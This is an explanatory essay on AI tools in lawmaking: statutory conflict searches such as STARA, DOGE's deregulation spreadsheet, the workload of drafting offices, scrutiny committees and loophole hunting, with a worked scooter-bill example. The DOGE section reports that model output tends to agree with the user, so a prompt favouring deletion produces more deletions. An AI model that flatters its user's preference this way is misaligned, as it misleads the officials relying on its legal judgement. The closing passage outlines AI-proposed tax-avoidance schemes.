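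A higher level of government occupies the field when it intends its own law to be the only one on a subject. Suppose national law limits scooters to 20 km/h and a town sets a limit of 15. A rider doing 14 obeys both, so a constraint solver would find no conflict, but the town's limit is void if the national legislature intended its limit to be the only one. Local law can also contradict higher law directly. According to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), San Francisco's code probably violates a federal ban on citizenship discrimination by requiring anyone working on a public works contract to be a citizen.

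### What Loper Bright changed

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, US judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently, including when the statute defined the agency's own powers. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). ELR's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) summarises the dispute, in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers on their boats, arguing that the statute didn't authorise the agency to charge them.

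Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consult the agency's interpretation. The U.S. Supreme Court left in place deferential review of agencies' policy choices and factual findings. It also accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion.

Suppose a US statute lets an agency "regulate the parking of rented scooters", and the agency makes a rule that charges operators $40 per scooter. "Regulate" might or might not include charging fees. Before 2024, the agency's lawyers had to show only that the reading that allows fees was reasonable, but now they have to show that it is the better one. A language model can list the arguments for each reading, but its choice between them is a prediction of how judges would rule.

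*The End of the Chevron Era* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) points out that the decision rests on the premise that every statute has a single best meaning. Even if that is true, competent lawyers can disagree about what that meaning is. In November 2026, state attorneys general sued the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) over a rule that requires people in federally subsidised housing to prove eligible immigration status. *Lawsuits pile up over HUD mixed-status rule* (Smith, 2026) reports that the attorneys general, housing authorities and tenant groups challenging the rule all argue that it exceeds the department's authority. No check of the draft could have settled that question before a court rules on it.

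A model can still help find the statutory power behind a regulation, but someone has to decide how far that power extends. The Nondelegation Project uses language models to link US regulations to the statutes they cite as authority. Its researchers chose Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and scored 94% for accuracy in their tests, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

### How an AI search for conflicts works

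An enabling power is usually easy to find because the regulation cites it, but a conflicting statute could be anywhere in the statute book. The US Code alone has about 33 million words. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had Columbia students search the Code for provisions that discriminated by sex. They used 59 keywords, and the resulting list was "extensive, but not exhaustive".

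An AI search replaces most of the keyword work with reading:

1. A program splits the statute book into provisions.
2. It retrieves the provisions that might matter.
3. A language model judges each one against a written question.
4. A lawyer reads the hits.

The best-documented system of this kind is the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which Surani, Gailmard and colleagues built at Stanford and describe in *What Is the Law?* (2025). It searches for every provision of a type the user describes, such as laws that create a crime.

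Splitting statutes into pieces is difficult because many provisions are fragments. One paragraph of the US Code consists of the words "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and a list of what they might result from. It makes sense only with the opening words of the section, which show that it is an item in a plan the President must send to Congress. STARA therefore attaches the headings, relevant definitions, opening words and any closing qualification to each piece. In a search for federal crimes, precision was 58% with the bare text and 76% with better prompts. Adding the opening and closing words raised it to 96%, and adding everything else raised it to 98%.

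STARA then applies a broad keyword filter, which typically leaves several thousand provisions for a language model to read. The user can switch the filter off and pay for the model to read everything. The 2025 tests used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, but any capable model can do the job.

The wording of the question can also affect whether a model reports a conflict. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six recent models on tax cases with contradictory facts. The strongest models calculated an answer as if nothing were wrong, but reported the contradiction when asked to verify the same case. The study tested conflicts between facts, not laws, but its results are a reason to ask about legal conflicts directly rather than expect the model that drafted a bill to report them unprompted.

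The lawyer reviewing the search results needs to confirm that the rules are real and work out which one controls. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which presents a searchable collection of US local ordinances, warns that retrieving a rule doesn't determine which rule controls a particular case. A city ordinance, a county ordinance and a state statute may all apply to the same pavement.

### STARA's recall and precision

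Surani and colleagues compared STARA's results with lists that people had already compiled.

| Search | Provisions or bodies already listed | New ones found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that agencies owe Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The precision figures come from samples of 50 results per search. Recall was measured only against provisions people had already found. For the reports to Congress, these were about a fifth of the sections STARA eventually identified (1,449 of 6,814). If people had found the easy ones first, STARA's recall for the rest could be lower. The researchers also acknowledge that STARA and the earlier compilers both used keyword filters and may have missed the same provisions.

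In March 2026, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test of STARA, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states. Some of the researchers had also helped develop STARA. They took the answers from tables that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. STARA's precision was 76% and its recall 87%. But when the researchers read its 181 apparent false alarms, they found that 135 were real provisions the attorneys had missed. Correcting for these raised precision to 94% and recall to 89%. Even the corrected recall may be too high, because the researchers concentrated on cases where STARA and the attorneys disagreed, which leaves out any provisions both missed.

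STARA still missed some relevant provisions because they used unusual wording, and the keyword filter removed them before the model could read them. It missed a rule about part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because the rule was in regulations or policy documents and STARA searched only statutes. It also gave Michigan's old formula for weekly benefits, which applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal databases should record repeals, suspensions and court rulings that a law is invalid, because searching for similar wording doesn't show whether a law is still in force.

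Commercial tools did worse. Westlaw's AI survey tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 83% for STARA before the corrections. Lexis+ AI also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all states at once. The vendors may have improved both products since.

None of these tests measured how well STARA finds conflicts with a new bill. Its developers suggest that legislative staff could use it to see how a proposal affects existing law, but they tested it on finding provisions of a known type. Conflicts are probably harder to find, because a provision can conflict with a bill in ways nobody thought to describe in the question.

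### San Francisco's reporting rules

San Francisco's City Attorney used STARA to find reports that the law requires city departments to write. The search covered about 16 million words of municipal code and resolutions and found 528 required reports, including one on newspaper racks due every two years. The office then asked departments which reports still served a purpose, and proposed deleting or merging 36% of the requirements the city could amend.

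In the separate search for commissions, STARA took 20 minutes and used $0.86 of computing. Surani and colleagues estimated that a manual search would cost about $3,000. Two city employees who searched part of the code by hand for about two hours found 60% and 86% of the commissions already known to be there.

Deciding what to do with the results was slower. The ordinance on reports was 362 pages long when the Board of Supervisors passed it seven to four in July 2026 (Mission Local, 2026). The board had delayed the vote for two weeks because several supervisors and the board's clerk couldn't understand all the changes. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Claude to understand them. During the delay, amendments restored several reports, including some with domestic violence data from the police and the district attorney. The final text still reduced the audit of the city's surveillance technology from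 every year to every five years, which Supervisor Jackie Fielder opposed on civil liberties grounds. STARA could find the audit requirement, but whether the city needs an annual audit is a policy question, which is hard to decide well in a vote on 362 pages.

### DOGE's deregulation tool

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), created to shrink the US federal government, used AI to look for regulations that no statute requires. The tool was supposed to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations, and DOGE estimated that roughly 100,000 could be eliminated. The Washington Post revealed the plan in July 2025 (excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*). At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the tool had already contributed to decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had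 made several errors. According to beSpacific's *DOGE’s AI tool misreads law*, the output contained false claims in several places that the regulations' drafters had misunderstood the law, because the tool had misread the wording.

Documents later released under freedom of information law describe the procedure. Under the instructions in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), HUD staff used a spreadsheet that listed each section with the tool's "yes" or "no" on whether a statute required it. Staff could overrule the tool, and the spreadsheet had a column for legal review, but deletion was "the default case". Staff had to write three or four sentences to keep a section marked "no" and only one to delete a section marked "yes".

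The spreadsheet's main question also differs from the enabling-power question. A statute that says a department "may" make housing rules authorises many rules without requiring any particular one. Deleting one of those rules is a policy choice, and the tool's criteria mixed policy with law. One criterion, which DOGE derived partly from *Loper Bright*, was whether the rule had a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Another was whether its costs to private parties appeared to outweigh the public benefits. A reviewer who sees "delete" needs to know whether the reasons were legal or policy ones.

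A "no" in the spreadsheet was much harder to verify than a "yes", which should come with a statutory section that a lawyer can read. A "no" means that the model found no such section in the statutes it received, which were only those that the regulations themselves cite. If a different statute or a court order required the rule, nothing in the model's input would have shown it.

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the tool. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reported in May 2026 that it was unclear whether HUD had rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation, and that the department's inventory of AI uses doesn't include the tool. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that a prompt favouring deletion would produce more deletions, because model output tends to agree with the user. If 1% of the 100,000 deletions were mistakes,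 agencies would lose 1,000 rules that statutes require.

### Clause 3 and the City Streets Act

Suppose that the scooter bill's imaginary country also has a City Streets Act, and that section 12 reads:

> No body other than a council may levy a fee on a business for using a public way.

The Act never mentions scooters. Section 12 uses the words "business", "fee" and "public way", so a reviewer who searches the statute book for "scooter", "operator", "charge" or "footway" won't find it. Adding "fee" to the search would return section 12, but also every provision on passport fees and court fees.

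To search by legal effect, the reviewer first describes what clause 3 does without using its vocabulary. It makes a business pay money to the government, apparently because the business keeps equipment in the street. The question for the model could then be:

> Does this provision say who may, or may not, make businesses pay for using streets?

A model given section 12 and this question should flag the section, unless a keyword filter has already removed it. Clause 3 may have other effects, so the reviewer should also ask about taxes and business licences.

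The lawyer who receives the hit then has to work out whether there is a conflict. Clause 3 doesn't specify who gets the $40 or what it is for.

| Purpose of the $40 | Conflict with section 12? |
|---|---|
| Use of the footway, paid to the minister | Yes |
| Use of the footway, paid to the council | Perhaps not, but councils may object that the bill sets their fee for them |
| A licence to rent out scooters, wherever the operator keeps them | Probably not |

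If the bill passes with this conflict, a court may hold that the newer statute prevails. But courts are reluctant to conclude that a legislature repealed part of an older law without saying so, and a judge might try to read clause 3 as a licence fee instead. The drafter can avoid the uncertainty by asking the official what the charge is for. If the government wants to take this power from councils, clause 3 can begin "Despite section 12 of the City Streets Act". Without those words, the minister might later use clause 6 to amend the City Streets Act by order, and scrutiny committees report that kind of use to Parliament. If clause 3 were in a regulation, section 12 would normally prevail, because a statute outranks a regulation.

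Anyone can confirm this conflict by reading clause 3 and section 12 side by side. It is harder to know what to make of a search that finds nothing. Suppose three existing provisions conflict with a bill, and the search has an 89% chance of finding each one, which was STARA's corrected recall on unemployment law. If the misses are independent, the chance of overlooking at least one is

1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30%.

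Repeating the search with different questions would lower that figure, but not for laws missing from the database. A reviewer who reports a clean result should therefore list the codes searched, the date of each version, any keyword filter and the questions put to the model.

A check could wrongly find no conflict even if it retrieved every relevant provision, because the courts decide what those provisions mean. Suppose another old statute lets only councils license "stalls" in the street. The model and the lawyer might both read it and see no conflict, but a judge might later hold that a row of rental scooters is a stall.

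## What drafting offices and scrutiny committees catch

To settle the conflict between clause 3 and the City Streets Act, a lawyer has to ask the official what the $40 is for. Lawyers in a drafting office ask such questions before they write anything, and the answers reveal faults that no database search or solver would find.

### Questions before the first draft

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel says its attorneys must first understand the problem a Member of Congress wants to solve, the relevant facts and law, and the Member's intended solution, which can take a lot of consultation. An attorney must stay impartial, and may draft a bill for a committee and then amendments for Members on all sides of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014), an attorney-client relationship covers these conversations, so a Member can speak frankly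 about what a bill is for.

British departments have to put much of this in writing. The Cabinet Office's *Working with Parliamentary Counsel checklist* (2011) tells them to explain how the existing law gets in the way of the policy, list everything that has to change, and say why each change would have the intended effect. Jessica de Mounteney, who heads the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, told Brecknell (2026) that some instructions arrive complete and others are little more than an idea. Sometimes her drafters have to tell a department that what it has asked for wouldn't change the law. She also thinks that if a provision is very hard to draft, the policy behind it probably doesn't make sense.

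A drafter who received only the request for fewer scooters on footways might ask what happens to an operator who breaks the new rules. Clauses 3, 4 and 5 of the Rented Scooter Bill impose duties, but the bill sets no penalty and gives nobody the job of enforcing them. A citation lookup, a trial edit and a solver would all miss this omission, because they work only on the words in the draft.

On a British government bill, the second drafter can read what the first has written. A colleague who missed the conversations with the department is useful for this because, like a judge, they have only the words to go on.

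### Credit, deduction, exclusion or grant

The drafter also chooses the legal form. Wade Ballou, who led the House office from 2016 to 2024, gave Politico an example of a choice that AI finds difficult: whether a bill should provide money as a grant or through the tax system, as a credit, a deduction or an exclusion. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* repeats his example. Ballou joined the office's tax team in 1996, according to the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Wade Ballou* (2024), so he had spent decades on such choices.

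Suppose a government wants to give people $1,000 towards their own electric scooter. A tax credit reduces the tax bill. A deduction reduces taxable income, and an exclusion leaves certain money, such as a payment from an employer, out of taxable income. The table compares someone who owes no income tax with someone who owes $5,000 and whose top tax rate is 30%.

| Form of the $1,000 | Benefit to the person who owes nothing | Benefit to the person who owes $5,000 |
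|---|---|---|
| Tax-free grant | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Credit that the state pays out if it exceeds the tax due | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Credit that can only reduce the tax due | $0 | $1,000 |
| Deduction | $0 | $300 |
| Exclusion of $1,000 from an employer | No tax saved | $300 of tax saved |

A model could draft any of these without a single wrong citation or undefined term. Ballou gave an expert opinion, not a test result, and a current model can probably explain the differences well if asked. But a staffer who types "write a bill to help people buy scooters" hasn't asked for that explanation. The model has to pick a form, and the staffer may not notice that it made a choice about whether poor people get anything.

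Definitions can hide the same kind of choice. Someone who works with the House office told Politico that a bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Software that checks definitions would pass this one, since the bill defines the term and uses it consistently. An attorney who has drafted for the programme before is more likely to remember who else takes part in it.

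### The load on the House office

Warren Burke, the office's current head, reported in his April 2025 testimony, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, that the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). Members introduced only 10,564 bills in that time, so the office prepared almost three for each one that became public. It had 68 attorneys in 2024, so each handled about 760 bills and amendments on average over the two years, or three every two working days. Many must have been short, but the annual defence bill was 1,008 pages long when it left committee. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments to it, and the version the House passed was 1,484 pages long.

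The office has hired quickly, but new attorneys take time to become useful. In the table, combined experience is the number of attorneys multiplied by their average years of service.

| | 2018 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 47 | 68 | +45% |
| Average experience | 15.5 years | 11.4 years | −26% |
| Combined experience | 729 years | 775 years | +6% |
| House bills introduced in that two-year Congress | 7,401 | 10,564 | +43% |

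By the end of 2025 the office had 78 attorneys, 58% of them with less than ten years' service, according to The Next Web's account of Burke's March 2026 testimony. The experts in each field of law also have to train the newcomers, which Burke called a bottleneck. He eased it in 2025 by rehiring four former attorneys who needed no training. He also told the appropriators that the workload leaves too little time for collaborative drafting sessions, where attorneys and congressional staff work through a text together. In such a session, a staffer would learn, for example, that a deduction does nothing for people who owe no tax.

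Courts may also be adding to the work. Burke said a court decision, presumably *Loper Bright*, may be leading Members to ask for more detailed bills (Roll Call, *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing*, 2025).

One of Burke's remedies is a "formatting only" track, on which the office now puts a client's text into the proper format without any legal review. This is sensible, because some clients don't want a full review and the attorneys can spend the time on those who do. But a model-written bill can now look to outside readers like the work of the office's attorneys when none of them has considered whether it would function as law. A committee that receives a bill should ask which track it took.

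### Is there a flood?

Two very different figures for the growth in requests are in circulation. In the first 60 days of the current Congress, which began in January 2025, the office received 5,623 requests, 72% more than the 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Over the first 13 months it received 23,239, only 5.7% more than the previous 21,979. Both figures can be correct. Subtracting the first 60 days from each total leaves

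23,239 − 5,623 = 17,616 requests, compared with 21,979 − 3,271 = 18,708.

After the early rush, requests ran about 6% below the previous Congress's level. Members may have sent in their ideas sooner. The 72% figure is a poor measure of any surge in requests caused by AI, and the longer series doesn't show one, at least up to early 2026.

AI could still have made each request harder to handle, since a one-page idea and a 200-page model-written bill each count as one request. Burke was predicting an increase when he wrote in March that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". Four congressional staffers told Politico that AI use in drafting is becoming routine in the House.

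Politico also reported that no bill either chamber has voted on has turned out to be entirely AI-written. This is mildly reassuring, but staff who use AI tend not to mention it, and the finding doesn't rule out bills in which a model wrote only part of the text, such as a definition that decides who gets money.

### Why a bad draft can cost more than none

The strongest claim, that fixing an AI draft takes longer than writing a new one, comes from one unnamed person who has advised the House office. Nobody seems to have timed it. Burke makes the milder claim that text from outside the office, whether written by a person or a machine, often takes significantly longer to review and revise.

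The scooter bill shows why. If the official sends a drafter the bill instead of the request, the drafter still needs answers to all the usual questions, and also has to find out whether anybody wanted each provision. Clause 5, for example, bans operators from moving scooters between 8 and 11 a.m. The minister may want vans off the streets in the rush hour, or the model may have made the ban up. If the official doesn't know where it came from, the drafter can quickly delete it. But if the minister has already seen the draft and liked that clause, the drafter has to write a workable version of a rule that nobody had thought of a week earlier.

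The drafter must also check every section number and figure. A clumsy sentence in a human draft often shows where the writer was confused, but a model's errors can't be found this way.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* places this in a longer history. For much of the postwar period, members of the House tax committee could settle a policy in outline before anyone wrote statutory text. Ward Hussey, the office's main tax drafter, then questioned their staff about consequences and alternatives before he started writing. In the mid-1990s the committee began to require legislative language before it would consider a proposal, and outside groups supplied more text. On this account, a staffer who uses a chatbot to turn an idea straight into a bill is completing a much older shift away from working out the policy before drafting.

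The same post suggests that models would be better used to help with the back-and-forth between policy and text. De Mounteney said in January 2026 that language models couldn't do the analysis needed to question a policy proposal. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an official could reasonably ask one to list every decision a bill on scooters would require, then make those decisions and send them to the drafting office in plain English. The office would benefit from the model without having to dissect clauses it had drafted.

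Drafters have had less freedom to experiment than their clients. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the House's program for showing how a bill changes current law, told Politico that Members and interest groups can write with AI while the office's attorneys can't use commercial tools. But Burke had reported in March that a group of the office's staff was evaluating Microsoft's Copilot, with the House's authorisation, for tasks such as legal research. De Mounteney worries about training. Drafters acquire judgement over years of junior work, and about ten of her office's roughly 50 people will retire in the next seven to nine years. If a model does the junior work, the office will need another way to train people to tell when the model is wrong.

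### Scrutiny committees and clause 6

After a text leaves the drafting office, a scrutiny committee may check it for a narrower set of faults. Each committee applies fixed grounds, so its reports are predictable and a reviewer can use the grounds as a checklist.

| Committee | What it reads | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments (UK) | Regulations and orders | Doubt about whether the enabling power allows a provision, an unexpected use of the power, unauthorised retrospective effect, a bar on going to court, unclear meaning, defective drafting |
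| Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee (House of Lords) | The powers that a bill gives to ministers | Powers that Parliament should keep, and powers with too little parliamentary control over their use |
| Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills (Australian Senate) | All bills | Undue interference with personal rights, vaguely defined official powers, decisions that nobody can challenge, and the same two faults in delegated powers |

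Clause 6 of the scooter bill lets the minister "by order amend any Act to give effect to this Act". This is a Henry VIII power, and both committees that read bills would almost certainly object to it.

They would want to know why the minister needs this power. Governments often have a good reason, because a new law can leave dozens of outdated references in older ones, and correcting each by statute would be a poor use of Parliament's time. That would justify a power to make small consequential changes, but clause 6 goes much further. "Any Act" includes the statutes on elections and income tax, and arguably the scooter Act itself once passed. The only limit is that the order must "give effect to this Act". A minister might argue that lowering the threshold in clause 2 from 50 scooters to five gives the Act more effect, while an operator with ten scooters would answer that it changes the Act.

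The committees would also ask how Parliament controls the orders. Clause 6 doesn't require either House to approve an order or allow either House to annul one. The Lords committee normally expects both Houses to approve any order that changes a statute, and wants a full explanation if the government proposes less. The Australian committee would usually write to the minister asking for a justification and publish the reply.

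The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments wouldn't see clause 6 in the bill, but it would see the orders that ministers later made under it. Suppose the minister used one of these orders to repeal section 12 of the City Streets Act. The $40 charge needs only an exception to section 12, so the committee could report a doubt about whether clause 6 allows the minister to repeal the whole section.

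A drafter who puts these questions to the official may find that clause 6 has no work to do. If clause 3 expressly overrides section 12, the known conflict is gone. If the government still fears that it has overlooked something, a narrower clause would do:

> **6.** The minister may by order make changes to other Acts that are necessary because of section 3. An order has no effect until both Houses have approved it.

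These committees can only advise, and they report only on the grounds in their remit. The Lords committee would have no reason to mention that clauses 4 and 5 contradict each other, since neither gives anyone a power to make law. The US Congress has no committee with this job, so an attorney or a Member would have to notice a clause like this one.

### Errors that got through

Human drafters and reviewers have let through mistakes far more serious than a fake citation. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 called for each state to establish an exchange, a marketplace where people without insurance from an employer can buy it. The federal government would establish the exchange if a state didn't. The Act gave tax credits to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State", and it defined "State" as the 50 states and the District of Columbia. By 2015, 34 states had left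 their exchanges to the federal government, and the Act, read literally, gave no credits to people in those states.

The Affordable Care Act offered tax credits for insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State". In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that people who used the federal exchange could also have the credits, because the rest of the Act would make little sense otherwise. The majority criticized the Act's "inartful drafting" and noted that it had three sections numbered 1563. The challengers denied that the phrase was a slip and argued that Congress had meant to push states into setting up exchanges. Whether or not it was a slip, the wording left millions of people waiting to learn if they could afford their insurance.

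A program could have found the duplicate section numbers in seconds. The phrase about exchanges is harder to catch because its grammar, definition and cross-reference all work. A reviewer would have had to pick a particular person, such as a waiter in a state with a federal exchange, and work through the Act's provisions to see whether that person gets the credit.

Before the 2017 tax law, shops, restaurants and tenants who refitted the inside of a building could deduct the cost over 15 years under three separate categories. Congress merged the three into one, "qualified improvement property". The bill removed the old categories from the list of 15-year property but didn't add the new one, so the default of 39 years applied. The same law let businesses deduct the whole cost of many investments at once, but only for property with a period of 20 years or less, so the omission excluded these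 refits from that deduction too.

Suppose a restaurant spent $390,000 on a refit in 2018. Congress had intended to let it deduct the full amount that year, but the law as enacted allowed only about $10,000 a year until the 2050s. Businesses had to plan around this error until March 2020, when Congress corrected it with effect back to the start of 2018.

Software that applies amendments would not have flagged the mistake, because every edit in the bill worked. But the explanation accompanying the final bill described a 15-year period for the new category, and anyone comparing that sentence with the amended list would have found no matching entry. A language model could now make this comparison for every sentence of an explanatory document, which may be one of its more valuable uses. The check works only if the explanation comes from the people who made the policy. If a model wrote the explanation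 from the bill's text, it will have the same gap as the bill.

The tax law went from introduction to signature in seven weeks. More time might have helped, but Manfred Kohler argues in the drafters' journal *Loophole* (2026) that lawmaking has become so complex that drafters should stop trying to write flawless laws and focus on making them as rational as they can.

### What a second reader adds

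Experiments with planted errors suggest that one careful reading isn't enough. The human raters in the LegalWiz test noticed only 43% of the planted contradictions, and most of the law students who were willing to certify the Catala code had missed its reversed sign. Professional drafters would probably do better than either group.

If each reader has a 43% chance of noticing an error, and the readers miss errors independently, two of them will catch

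1 − 0.57² ≈ 68%

and three will catch about 81%. Real readers aren't independent. Two tax lawyers with the same training will tend to overlook the same things, and a colleague who has already heard that a draft is fine may read it less closely. It helps to give readers different tasks, for example having one follow the money for several imaginary people while another compares the text with the instructions.

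Two separate readings also allow a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one drafter finds 12 errors in an AI-written bill, a colleague finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The colleague found half of the first drafter's errors, so perhaps the colleague finds about half of all errors. Ten would then be half of the total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors.

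Together the two readers found 16 errors, which leaves an estimated four or so undetected. The estimate is usually too low, because both readers find the easy errors and the overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. The method also fails if the readers talk to each other before they finish. Still, the estimate gives an office a better reason to order a third reading than a feeling about the draft would.

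An office could also plant errors in drafts to measure what share its reviewers catch. These should include omissions as well as wrong words, such as a deleted penalty clause or a new category left off a list, because nothing in the text marks what is missing.

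## Searching a draft for loopholes

Drafters could correct every fault found so far in the Rented Scooter Bill and still leave companies an easy way to avoid the $40 charge. Under clause 2, an operator is a person who offers 50 or more scooters for rent, so a firm with 200 scooters owes

200 × $40 = $8,000 a year.

But the law generally treats each company as a separate person. If the owner divides the fleet among five companies with 40 scooters each, none of them is an operator, so none owes anything. They also escape clause 5, which bans only operators from moving scooters in the morning. Running the four extra companies probably costs less than $8,000 a year.

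A firm can pay nothing without using a loophole. A hotel that rents ten scooters to its guests pays nothing because the threshold is meant to exempt small businesses. If a drafting error made clause 2 say "50 or fewer", the firm with 200 scooters would pay nothing without having to do anything. The five companies use a loophole because their owner has rearranged the business to fit an exemption intended for others.

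A firm that stops at 49 scooters is a harder case. A fiftieth scooter would cost it $2,000 a year in charges, so it has a strong reason not to grow. The firm is avoiding the charge, but it is also small, and the point of the threshold was presumably to spare small firms. The reviewer can't be sure, because the number 50 came from the model and no minister has said whom the threshold should protect. Even specialists disagree about what counts as a tax shelter. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Tax Shelters*, Zelenak (2023) agrees with the tax scholar Jonathan Choi that courts should read tax statutes in light of their purpose, but defines a tax shelter differently.

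### Two repairs to clause 2

The drafter could count all the scooters in a business group together:

> **2.** In this Act, "operator" means a person who offers scooters for rent, if that person and everyone under common control with that person together offer 50 or more.

Each of the five companies now owes $1,600, which brings the total back to $8,000. But the bill also has to define control. If control means owning more than half of a company's shares, a firm can look up whether it has to pay, but an owner can also see how to avoid paying, such as by putting each company in a different relative's name. If control means the power to decide how a company is run, the definition may cover the relatives. It may also cover independent owners who rent out scooters through one brand's app on that brand's terms, and they would need a lawyer to find out whether it does.

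The other repair is a general anti-avoidance rule, which cancels the benefit of any arrangement that someone makes to avoid a duty, whatever form it takes. Several countries have one in their tax law. For the scooter bill it might read:

> **3A.** A person who enters into an arrangement mainly to avoid the charge in section 3 must pay the charge as if the arrangement did not exist.

This covers schemes the drafter hasn't thought of. But a company can no longer work out what it owes from its number of scooters and its share register, because the amount depends on its motives. An owner may have set up a separate company in each of five towns to attract local investors, or to stop one lawsuit from bankrupting the whole business.

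| Arrangement | Original bill | Common control (over half the shares) | General anti-avoidance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with 200 scooters | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Five companies with 40 each and one owner | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000, if avoiding the charge was the main motive |
| Five companies with 40 each, owned by five relatives | $0 | $0 | Depends on the motive |
| Two 30-scooter firms in different towns, both owned by one investment fund | $0 | $2,400 | $0, unless the fund split them to avoid the charge |
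| One firm that stops at 49 | $0 | $0 | Unclear |

The two 30-scooter firms may not know of each other, yet both would owe the charge under the common-control test. The firm that stops at 49 scooters risks being charged under clause 3A because it limited its fleet to avoid the charge. The drafter could restrict the rule to arrangements "contrary to the purpose of this Act", but would then have to state that purpose in the Act.

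Charging every firm from its first scooter would remove any reason for firms to split and make clear who pays. The hotel would then owe $400 a year, and the minister would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

### A search procedure

A reviewer can look for other loopholes in five steps:

1. List every threshold, definition, exception and date in the draft.
2. For each one, ask what a person who wants to avoid the duty would do.
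3. Have several people and several models propose schemes, without showing them each other's answers.
4. Write down the facts of each scheme and go through the text word by word to see what the person would owe.
5. Ask the official whether the government can accept the result.

For the scooter bill, the first four steps might produce this:

| Words | Scheme | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| "50 or more scooters" | Split the fleet among five companies | Yes |
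| "for rent" | Sell the customer the scooter at the start of each ride and buy it back at the end | Doubtful, because a court may call this renting |
| "An operator must not move a scooter" | Give customers free rides if they move scooters between 8 and 11 a.m. | Probably, because clause 5 doesn't mention customers |
| "unless the vehicle or rented scooter is disabled" | Lock the motor remotely after each ride, so that every parked scooter is "disabled" | Only if "disabled" includes a scooter that its owner has switched off |

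The last scheme uses section 40(2) of the Road Vehicles Act as it would read if clause 1 changed "vehicle" in both places. If a court accepted this scheme, customers could leave scooters on any footway and the bill would lose its main effect. Somebody who knows that rental scooters lock after each ride is much more likely to think of it. This is a reason to include people from the trade in step 3.

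### Shelter Check

*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would search tax law for loopholes. Before Congress voted on a tax bill, a staffer would upload the text. The program would try combining it with existing statutes, regulations and rulings, and report any combination that lowered someone's tax. Judges could check draft opinions in the same way.

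One example is a scheme that a US appeals court allowed in *Summa Holdings* (2017). Congress had long let exporters pay commissions to a special type of company that owed no tax on them. In 1997 it created the Roth account, a retirement account with tax-free growth and withdrawals. Some owners of exporting businesses then had their Roth accounts own one of these special companies. The business deducted the commissions it paid, and the money passed through the company into the Roth account, where it could grow tax-free. Nobody could have found this scheme by reading the 1997 bill alone. If Congress had been warned, it could have barred Roth accounts from owning such companies.

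Checking a new law is much less work than searching all existing law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues imagine 100,000 existing authorities and schemes that combine two of them. A new law then creates 100,000 pairs to check, while the existing authorities form

100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion pairs.

This advantage shrinks if schemes combine more laws. If a scheme uses the new law and two existing ones, the drafter also has about 5 billion combinations to check. A program can skip those that look unpromising, but it may then miss one that works.

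The proposal favours recall over precision. Tax lawyers are good at rejecting schemes that won't work but bad at foreseeing new ones, so a missed scheme does more harm than a false alarm.

By 2025, language models could find some loopholes in tax law. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on 36 known US tax schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to write up. For each case, the models received the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and had to propose a scheme. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 proposals from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

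One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, a pooled investment that passes its gains and losses on to the participants. The fund makes two opposite bets, so that one gains as much as the other loses. Suppose that amount is $100 and the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund. The fund closes the losing bet first, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss. The other participants then pay in more money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%. When the fund closes the winning bet, the taxpayer has a $10 gain. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer can claim a net loss of $80.

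The expert gave this scheme the top mark. But the researchers later called it "probably a loser in court", according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026).

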